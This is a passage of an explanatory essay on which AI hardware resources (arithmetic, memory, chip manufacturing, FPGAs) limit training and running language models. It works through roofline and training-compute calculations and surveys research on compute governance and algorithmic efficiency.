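# Which Computing Hardware Most Determines What AI Can Do and What Harm It Can Cause: Arithmetic, Memory, Chip Manufacturing and FPGAs

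## The four hardware resources and how one of them becomes the limit

AI hardware consists of the processors that do the calculations for training and running artificial intelligence systems, the memory that stores data and delivers it to those processors, and the factories that make both. Most of the work runs on AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from chips for drawing images). Some runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture.

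More hardware generally means more AI, but which of a chip's specifications matter most can depend on who is asking. A forecaster wants to know whether a company with a certain stock of chips can train a model as good as its rivals', and how many customers it can then serve. A security analyst wants to know whether a small group of attackers with a few chips could run a capable model at all, how fast, and in how many copies.

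### What the hardware has to do

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is mostly a long list of numbers called parameters. A computer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into numbers, and combines those numbers with the parameters through multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes roughly 16 billion FLOP.

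Training is the search for good parameter values. The developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, repeatedly measuring how badly it predicts each next token and adjusting all the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. The total number of operations this takes is the training compute. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the field, estimates that Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Llama 3 is an open-weight model, which means Meta published its parameters for download, so many people can run it.

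Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The system keeps intermediate results in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text at every step. This cache grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3 8B, Patel and Singh calculate about half a gigabyte of cache for 4,000 tokens and 17 GB for 128,000, which is more memory than the model itself takes up.

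Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, an early open example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. It therefore needs only as much arithmetic as a much smaller model, but all its parameters have to be kept in memory because the next token may use any of the experts.

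### The four resources

Arithmetic throughput is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, measured in FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, is rated at about 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in AI.

Memory is two resources, capacity and bandwidth. Capacity is how much data fits, and bandwidth is how much can move between memory and processor each second. Most data-center AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies mounted beside the processor. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a catalog of specifications and speed tests, lists 80 GB and 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) for the H100, 141 GB and 4.8 TB/s for the H200, and 180 GB and 8 TB/s for the newer B200. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic throughput, so comparing them by FLOP/s alone hides the difference in their memory.

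Manufacturing capacity is how many chips the world's factories can make. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC and the memory makers depend on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build.

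In practice, programmable logic means FPGAs. *Recent Developments in Transformer Inference Deployment on FPGA Platforms* (Blankestijn, Odyurt and Yousefzadeh, 2026) describes the chip as an array of small logic blocks with configurable wiring between them. The blocks contain lookup tables, which are short stored lists that give an output for every combination of inputs. Rewriting the lists and rerouting the wires produces a different circuit on the same silicon. Modern FPGAs also have ready-made multiplying units and some fast on-chip memory, which the owner can connect but not alter.

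The usual alternatives to FPGAs are GPUs and ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, chips built for one kind of work). A GPU's circuits are as fixed as an ASIC's, but they can run a wider range of programs.

| Chip | Fixed at manufacture | What the owner can still change | Where it suits AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | All circuits, designed for many kinds of parallel calculation | The software, very freely | Training, and running models of any design |
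| ASIC (such as Google's TPU) | All circuits, designed for one kind of work | The software, within that kind of work | Large, steady workloads |
| FPGA | The logic blocks, multiplying units and on-chip memory | The circuit itself, as well as any software | Running models where delay, power or space is tight |

### When one resource becomes the limit

To finish a task, a chip has to perform some number of operations and move some number of bytes. Modern chips do both at the same time, so the slower activity sets the pace:

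time for the task = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic throughput) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

*All About Rooflines*, part of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses this model for AI chips. The model gives the best-case time because it assumes the two activities overlap fully. Without any overlap, the times would add, which at most doubles the total. Real chips also fall short of their ratings, and an H100 usually reaches 80 to 85% of its rated arithmetic speed. Neither correction matters much for finding the limit when the two times are far apart, as they often are.

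Take Llama 3 8B on one H100. The chip must read all 16 GB of parameters from memory, which takes 4.8 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s. Having fetched a parameter, it can use it for one token or for many. The arithmetic takes about 0.016 milliseconds per token. Leaving out the KV cache for the moment, the times come out like this:

| Tokens processed together | Calculating time | Data-moving time | Time for the task | What sets it |
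|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 ms | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | Memory bandwidth |
| 100 | 1.6 ms | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | Memory bandwidth |
| 300 | 4.9 ms | 4.8 ms | 4.9 ms | Nearly a tie |
| 1,000 | 16 ms | 4.8 ms | 16 ms | Arithmetic throughput |

Processing a hundred tokens together takes no longer than processing one, because memory bandwidth is the limit. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 tokens. This number follows from the chip's arithmetic throughput divided by its memory bandwidth, a ratio engineers call the ridge point.

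With a single token, doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the time, while doubling the arithmetic throughput would change nothing. With 1,000 tokens, the reverse is true. The binding constraint is the resource that would improve the result if there were slightly more of it, when more of the others would not. Improving the hardware can change which resource that is. At 1,000 tokens, four times the throughput would cut the calculating time to 4 milliseconds, but the task would still take 4.8 milliseconds because bandwidth would then be the limit, so the overall speed-up would be 3.4 times rather than four.

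The same numbers account for the difference in speed between reading a prompt (prefill) and writing an answer (decode). This chip takes about 16 milliseconds to read a 1,000-token prompt and about 4.8 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer for a single user. Both tasks need almost the same number of operations, but decode takes longer because the chip has to fetch all the parameters again for every token.

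Memory capacity works differently because a model either fits on a chip or doesn't. The larger Llama 3 70B needs 140 GB for its parameters at two bytes each, which is too much for an H100. An H200 can hold the parameters with 1 GB to spare, but a 4,000-token conversation needs 1.3 GB of cache. A B200 has room for that conversation but not for one of 128,000 tokens, which would need 43 GB of cache. When a model doesn't fit, operators can split it across several chips or store each parameter less precisely. At four bits each, the 70 billion parameters take up 35 GB and fit on a single H100. Patel and Singh describe the loss of accuracy as minimal for the better methods of reducing precision.

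A developer may run short of data, skilled people or electricity before any kind of chip becomes the limit. Epoch AI points out that chips sit in warehouses when the grid cannot power them.

### Why the answer depends on the question

In training, thousands of tokens pass through the same parameters together, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of 128 GPUs sharing a batch of about 2 million tokens, or 16,000 per chip, which is about fifty times the switching point in the table above. So arithmetic usually limits training, provided the chips can exchange their results quickly enough. That condition is a serious constraint at large scale. The formula still applies, but it now uses the bandwidth of the links between chips, which are much slower than the links to memory.

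Decode, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth. A company can process many users' tokens together so that each read of the parameters produces more tokens, but every user needs a separate KV cache. On the H100 in the example, the 64 GB left beside Llama 3 8B would hold the caches for about 119 conversations of 4,000 tokens, well short of the 300 at which arithmetic would start to limit speed. Bandwidth remains the limit because memory capacity runs out first.

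The limiting resource can be different again for the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI notes that chip production grows only as fast as its slowest step. Suppose factories can make enough processors for 1 million chips a year, but only 6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and each chip needs eight stacks. They can finish 750,000 chips, and only more HBM would raise that number. Epoch AI thinks something close to this happened in late 2025, when HBM was "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chip production. Yet all 750,000 chips might be used for training runs limited by arithmetic. The supply of memory would then limit the total amount of training, even though more memory bandwidth would not speed up any training run on existing chips.

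Attackers differ from developers mainly in that they can use a model someone else has trained. Training Llama 3 8B would take one H100 about 23 years at its full rated speed, but someone who downloads the finished parameters can generate a token every 5 milliseconds on the same chip. Training compute, the quantity forecasters watch most closely, therefore doesn't limit an attacker who is content with an open-weight model. That attacker needs enough memory to hold the model, enough bandwidth to run it at a useful speed, and more chips if the attack requires many copies at once. An attacker who uses a commercial chatbot needs almost no hardware, while one who needs a model that nobody offers faces the same hardware requirements as a developer.

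### The rival views

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power deserves the most attention. General performance improves predictably as developers put more compute into training. Hardware is also easier to govern than data or algorithms, which people can copy freely. Large clusters are visible, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count them. Several governments already write export rules and reporting thresholds in terms of computing power. The paper concedes that specialized systems can do impressive things with far less compute than the leading models, and that small-scale uses, such as military applications, could pose major risks that controls on compute would miss.

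Patel and Singh call memory, not arithmetic, the decisive constraint on speeding up language models. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, reach a similar conclusion about running models in data centers. They observe that Nvidia GPUs' throughput on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to widen. Mixture-of-experts designs and models that "think" at length before answering add to the demand for memory.

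This disagreement is partly about terminology. Sastry and colleagues use "compute" to cover the hardware as a whole, including HBM, even though people usually measure it in FLOP. The engineers' evidence is mostly about decode, and Patel and Singh themselves class prefill as limited by arithmetic and call GPUs the workhorse of training. How far their claim extends to AI in general depends on how much of AI's benefits and harms comes from running models for longer rather than from training better ones.

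A more substantial disagreement is over how to measure capacity. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that covers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who tracked only arithmetic capacity would have missed more than half of the increase in the index.

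A third position is that the arrangement of the hardware matters as much as the amount. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that the same chips in two configurations can have entirely different capabilities, and cites an Nvidia system that runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. FPGAs offer the most control over arrangement, because their owner can design the circuit around one model and keep frequently used data on the chip, which reduces access to external memory. Blankestijn and colleagues consider FPGAs well suited to running parts of large language models, but find that memory is still the main limit because the parameters seldom fit on the chip. Their survey does not cover training.

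## Estimating how much capability comes from arithmetic

Arithmetic usually limits training, so the number of operations used to train a model is the obvious first guide to how capable it should be. Anyone who knows the model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate that number without access to the developer's data center.

### From a model's size to chip-days

The usual rule is:

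training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations per parameter are the multiplication and addition needed to run the model. The other four belong to the backward pass, where two trace the prediction error back through the network and two calculate how to adjust the parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count as active. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens within a text, which add little arithmetic at the text lengths common in training.

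DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company of the same name, makes a good test because its developer published so much about it. DeepSeek (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To turn this into chip time, divide by what one chip gets through in a day:

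chip-days = training compute ÷ (rated FLOP/s × utilization × 86,400 seconds)

Utilization is the share of the rated throughput that goes into the model's own calculations. It is much lower over a whole training run than on a single large multiplication, because the chips also wait for data and for one another. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same rated throughput (989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits) but slower links between chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% utilization for H800s. At 35%, the run takes about 110,000 chip-days.

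DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage. That is 111,000 chip-days, or 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips, so the estimate is almost exactly right. But 35% was the top of the range, and 15% would have given 256,000 chip-days. Without the reported GPU-hours, the estimate would have been uncertain by more than a factor of two.

The same arithmetic explains why DeepSeek-V3 seemed so cheap. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, on a similar number of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, which is also 11 times the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 uses. Both companies got about a third of the rated 16-bit speed from each chip. DeepSeek needed fewer GPU-hours because it designed a model that required less arithmetic, and V3 still outperformed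 other open models in DeepSeek's own tests.

### What more compute has bought

The case for arithmetic began with experiments on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that, when nothing else limited the model, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut loss by about 11%.

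Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the model's size from the amount of text:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however far a developer scaled up, because text is never fully predictable. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for it. DeepMind then built Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.94, and it beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark with about the same compute. The research that made compute well known as a predictor also found that developers had been wasting much of it.

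These remain the cleanest experiments on the question, because the researchers could vary the compute while keeping the method fixed. Their weakness is that nobody can tell from a loss of 1.94 which tasks a model will be able to do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is closer to what a forecaster wants. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have gained only 6 points a year. Much of the reasoning models' skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. These models also use more compute for each answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*,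 also say that improvements increasingly come after initial training, but that more compute in initial training still helps.

All of this takes arithmetic that the six-times rule omits. The omission is small for DeepSeek-V3, where everything after the main run took 124,000 GPU-hours, under 5% of the total. It could be large for a model that learns mainly by trial and error, and leading developers seldom publish the amounts.

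Reinforcement learning also gets fewer operations out of each chip, because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts, which is decode work. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20% in the body of their article and 1 to 10% in its appendix, which suggests that people outside the labs know little about the real figure. A chip at 10% utilization takes three and a half times as long to do the same number of operations as one at 35%.

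GPT-5 shows that ranking models by training compute can misjudge their capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute in the final training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier model that GPT-5 outperformed. Scaling up the newer post-training methods would have taken more time and compute, and Epoch thinks OpenAI chose not to wait because of market pressure. OpenAI probably still used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

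The supply of compute has meanwhile kept growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also finds that the leading training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that the extra time supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that the trend would reach around 2027. After that, any growth in training compute would have to come from more chips, faster chips or better utilization.

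Capability and compute have risen together, but that doesn't show how much of the capability comes from compute. Google has given a rare public answer for one of its own models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from the use of AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and to organizational investment.

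A month later, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI has sped up parts of the research without yet shortening the whole. But Google hasn't given percentages for either, so Argon is evidence that compute mattered but very little evidence of how much.

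### The research behind the final run

AI developers spend most of their research compute budgets on experiments, synthetic data (text that models write for use in training), and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They found 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

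The spending totals for the Chinese companies come from their own filings, but the costs of the final runs are estimates. Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute to chip-hours, using much the same formula as above, and priced an hour at $1.50 to $3.00. The training compute of MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 is so uncertain that the model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, in line with the others.

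These figures are also shares of spending, not of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore probably buys fewer FLOP, and final runs may account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, only an enormous difference in utilization could turn 10% of spending into a majority of operations.

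Companies behind the frontier presumably need fewer experiments, because they can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly avoid concluding much from three companies.

### How far better methods replace compute

One objection to treating arithmetic as decisive is that developers keep learning to do more with less of it. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, matching DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later and about 3.7 × 10²³ the year after that.

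This allows a rough division of the credit between arithmetic and better methods. Suppose a developer's training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with new chip capacity, while its methods become three times as efficient. Together, these gains are equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same fraction, so it makes sense to measure the gain on a logarithmic scale, where arithmetic accounts for about 45% of it. If compute grew fourfold instead, the figure would be 56%, so arithmetic and better methods matter about equally in both cases.

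That is only an illustration, since the threefold estimate predates reasoning models. A deeper problem is that the two factors aren't independent. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. If they need a lot of chips, then much of the progress credited to better methods is indirectly due to compute.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute it takes to develop new algorithms. He cataloged 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, tracing them through the earlier models on which those two built. For each method, he added up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it, including those used only for comparison, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models,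 took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips.

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations to develop. They produce a mathematically identical result faster, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across chips, was developed on hardware with the throughput of about 50 H100s.

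Barnett then looked at which methods would have been possible under a legal cap on compute. A limit of eight H100s would have excluded only about half of them, as would a limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

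Compute still matters a great deal for training large models. At 35% utilization, eight H100s could repeat all the Transformer experiments in about four hours, but they would need 38 years for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. A developer under such a cap could discover many methods but could not use them to train a large model.

The requirements are also rising. Among methods that took a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware they used grew 2.1-fold. Chips' performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips. If the trends continue to 2028, the median method will take around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap at that level, 10 to 100 times below what the leading developers used for training in 2025, might well slow progress.

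Barnett's numbers have errors in both directions. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and later full-scale tests often appear elsewhere or not at all, so the true compute behind each method was higher. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly or run their chips for longer, so the cap would exclude fewer methods than a simple count suggests. The catalog covers only the pre-training of open models, which leaves out the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress.

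It also counts every method once, however much it contributed. If the half that needed more than eight H100s produced most of the gains, the cap would have been far more damaging than "half" suggests. Nobody has measured this, and I think it is the largest gap in the argument.

Three companies put 77 to 90% of their research compute into work other than final runs, which would be odd if new methods took as little compute to find as Barnett's figures suggest. Failed experiments and tests at scale, which Barnett's method leaves out, are the most likely explanation. Another possible explanation is that labs with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly.

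### Borrowed capability and better data

Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, also weakens the link between compute and capability. DeepSeek used it to pass on reasoning skills from its R1 models to V3. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. The compute spent on the stronger model isn't counted in the student's total, so the student looks more efficient than it is.

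This matters most when the developer is a follower, and helps much less in predicting who will lead, since the leader has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI argues that learning from the leaders can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would move ahead in that time. No one has measured the size of this effect well, but Epoch AI's judgment is plausible, and the heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Z.ai supports it.

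A forecaster can use compute to identify the handful of companies that could lead, but smaller gaps in compute are a poor guide to how those companies rank. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet its models competed with OpenAI's best.

Data quality is harder to assess than algorithms or distillation. The six-times rule counts a token of spam the same as a token from a textbook. DeepSeek describes V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens as diverse and high-quality but, as Willison noted, gives no further details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's performance came from careful selection. Better data also depends partly on compute, because developers use chips to generate synthetic text and test which mixtures work.

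### Where estimates go wrong

Small slips in the chip-day formula produce large errors. DeepSeek-V3, with its reported 111,000 chip-days, makes it possible to see how large:

| Mistake | Estimated chip-days | Compared with the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that chips run at their rated 16-bit speed | 38,000 | About a third |
| Combining 35% utilization with the 8-bit rating | 72,000 | About two thirds |
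| Counting all 671 billion parameters as active | 2.0 million | 18 times |

Mixing number formats is the easiest mistake to make without noticing. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 16-bit ones. Denain and Wu put the H800's 8-bit rating at 1,513 trillion FLOP/s. The same training run therefore has a utilization of 35% against the 16-bit rating and 23% against the 8-bit rating, and each percentage gives the right answer only with its own rating. The same care applies to national or company totals, because the same chips have a much higher total in 8-bit FLOP/s than in 16-bit FLOP/s.

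Whether it is a mistake to count only the final run depends on who is doing the training. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers V3's training at an assumed rental price and, as the company states, excludes earlier research and experiments. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as they did at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, the full cost would have been between $25 million and $58 million. A developer that has to find its own training recipe will probably pay something like these larger amounts. One that already has a working recipe, from a published paper or a former employee of the lab that wrote it, may pay little more than the cost of the final run.

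## Testing whether memory is the limit

Estimating training compute works because training keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but running a trained model often leaves them nearly idle. Anyone with the chip's data sheet can calculate when this happens and how much of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

### The roofline test

Williams, Waterman and Patterson published the standard method in 2009 as the roofline model. It compares what a task needs with what a chip offers, in three steps:

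1. Count the operations and the bytes moved in one step of the task, and divide the first by the second. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits takes up 70 GB. To write one token for one user, the chip reads all 70 GB and performs 140 billion operations, which is 2 operations per byte.
2. Find the chip's ridge point by dividing its arithmetic throughput by its memory bandwidth. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 3.35 TB/s, so its ridge point is 591 operations per byte.
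3. Compare the two. Since 2 is far below 591, memory bandwidth is the limit.

At 3.35 TB/s the chip can read 70 GB about 48 times a second, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. The chip is then using 2 ÷ 591, or about 0.3%, of its arithmetic capacity.

The throughput in step 2 has to be for the number format the chip calculates in. With 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's ridge point is 295, and the single user takes up 0.7% of the throughput.

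### Many users and long conversations

Batching, or processing several users' tokens together, raises the number of operations per byte until the KV caches fill the memory. At 8 bits per parameter, Llama 3 70B leaves only 10 GB of the H100's memory free, enough for seven conversations of 4,000 tokens at 1.3 GB each.

Storing the parameters at 4 bits frees another 35 GB. These are best-case figures, since they assume that the chip reaches its rated bandwidth and that the software needs no memory of its own:

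| Llama 3 70B on one H100 | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of 8-bit arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit parameters, 1 conversation of 4,000 tokens | 71 GB | 47 | 47 | 0.4% |
| 8-bit parameters, 7 conversations of 4,000 tokens | 79 GB | 42 | 296 | 2% |
| 4-bit parameters, 34 conversations of 4,000 tokens | 79 GB | 42 | 1,440 | 11% |
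| 4-bit parameters, 1 conversation of 128,000 tokens | 78 GB | 43 | 43 | 1% |

Halving the size of the parameters increases total output almost fivefold, because the chip can hold five times as many conversations. One very long conversation uses up all of that gain.

More memory capacity would help, but it would not make arithmetic the limit. Reading one user's 4,000-token cache takes 0.39 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that user's next token takes less than 0.08 milliseconds, so each additional user adds more reading time than arithmetic time. For this model and chip, once conversations are longer than about 700 tokens, reading takes longer than arithmetic however many users there are. The switching point of about 300 tokens in the earlier Llama 3 8B example included only the time to read parameters, not the cache.

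Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reaches the same result for a much larger model. It analyzes Kimi K2.6, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. To write the answers (decoding), the rack spends 868 milliseconds reading parameters, however many users there are, plus 0.5 milliseconds per user reading caches. The arithmetic takes only 0.3 milliseconds per user, so memory bandwidth limits decoding at every batch size.

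Reading the prompts is the reverse. Prefill takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user and almost no additional data movement. Operators exploit the difference with chunked prefill, in which the chips work on the next users' prompts while they wait for data to write the current users' answers. The whole service then runs at the pace of whichever total is larger, and Epoch AI calculates that arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users per rack. (That calculation uses 0.5 milliseconds for the arithmetic of an answer. With the article's other figure of 0.3, the switching point would be about 1,100.)

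Real systems need more users to reach that point than the chips' rated speeds imply. Epoch AI checked its model against 111 speed tests of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes time spent moving data between chips. With both corrections, the switching point rises from 870 users to about 4,500.

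Every token in a prompt has to be compared with the earlier ones, so the arithmetic for those comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI finds that 25,000-token prompts reduce the switching point from 869 users to 130. Yet in the same article, it calls long-context work such as programming "more deeply memory-bound".

The two probably differ because Epoch AI's calculation treats every request as new. A programming agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, resends nearly the same long text at each step. If the operator has kept the cache, the chips can skip most of the prefill arithmetic, but they still have to store the cache and read it for every new token. Anyone assessing agents therefore needs to know how often operators reuse caches as well as how long the texts are.

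### Why mixture-of-experts models need so many users

Batching works less well for mixture-of-experts models, because two users' tokens usually go to different experts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, has 256 experts in each expert layer and sends each token to eight of them. If the model is generating text for 32 users at once and their tokens are spread evenly at random, the chips must read about 64% of the experts in each layer, and each expert they read serves fewer than two tokens on average.

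Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculated how many users different chips would need. They use two ratios, the ridge point and the amount of arithmetic bundled with each gigabyte of memory. The user numbers in the table are for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, stored at 4 bits:

| Chip | Memory | Ridge point (8-bit operations per byte) | Users needed to keep the arithmetic busy | Trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per GB |
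|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 591 | 148 | 12.4 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 412 | 103 | 7.0 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 584 | 146 | 12.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 626 | 157 | 12.0 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (desktop) | 128 GB | 916 | 229 | 0.98 |
| Groq LPU | 0.23 GB | 9 | 2 | 817 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 6 | 1 | 2,841 |

The user numbers leave out the KV cache, so they are minimums. For DeepSeek-R1, Yuan and Long multiply them by 32 (256 experts divided by eight), which gives about 4,700 users for the H100. That estimate is somewhat too high because every token also passes through shared parameters, for which batching works normally. Dividing R1's 671 billion total parameters by its 37 billion active ones gives a factor of 18, or about 2,700 users.

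A server with eight H100s can't hold that many conversations. Yuan and Long estimate that it can hold at most around 2,200 conversations of 32,000 tokens, but that seems about ten times too high. R1 compresses its cache the same way as Kimi K2.6, which needs about 35 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. A 32,000-token conversation would then take 1.1 GB, and the 240 GB left after loading R1's parameters would hold roughly 210 conversations.

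The last column of the table shows what a buyer has to pay for. R1 at 4 bits takes up about 400 GB, and H100s with that much memory provide around 5,000 trillion FLOP/s of arithmetic. Serving one user 20 tokens a second takes about 1.5 trillion FLOP/s.

Yuan and Long report that R1 used about 0.6% of the arithmetic capacity of an eight-H100 server while producing a total of 620 tokens a second. They attribute this to memory, but memory bandwidth explains only part of it. The server can read 400 GB about 67 times a second, and each read can produce one token for each of the test's hundred users, so it could have produced about 6,700 tokens a second, over ten times what it did. The 620 figure comes from a single benchmark published online, and slow software or communication between the chips probably accounts for most of the shortfall. Even at 6,700 tokens a second, the server would have left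 about 94% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

Large operators do much better by spreading the experts over many chips. DeepSeek's own service used groups of 144 H800s for decode, with about two experts per chip in each layer and thousands of users' tokens arriving together. Yuan and Long put its utilization at 20 to 25%, and report similar results from other groups on clusters of 96 to 320 chips. Each H100 produced 2,787 tokens a second on the 96-chip cluster, compared with about 34 on the eight-chip server at a speed users would tolerate. They estimate that a million tokens cost $0.26 on the cluster and $21 on the server.

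Yuan and Long wrote their paper to argue for a commercial chip, Skymizer's HTX-301, which has little arithmetic capacity and a lot of cheap, slow memory. They thank Skymizer's chief executive for help with the chip's specifications and prices. Their interest in the chip doesn't affect the ridge points, which anyone can recalculate from the makers' data sheets. The comparison with the eight-chip server deserves more suspicion, because a badly tuned server would make the HTX-301 look better.

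The roughly 80-fold difference between the server and the cluster is the most useful number for estimating capacity. Two organizations with the same kind of chip can differ that much in output per chip, depending on how many chips they can link together and how much work they have to run at once. Their chips would look equal in a count of FLOP/s.

### Memory in training

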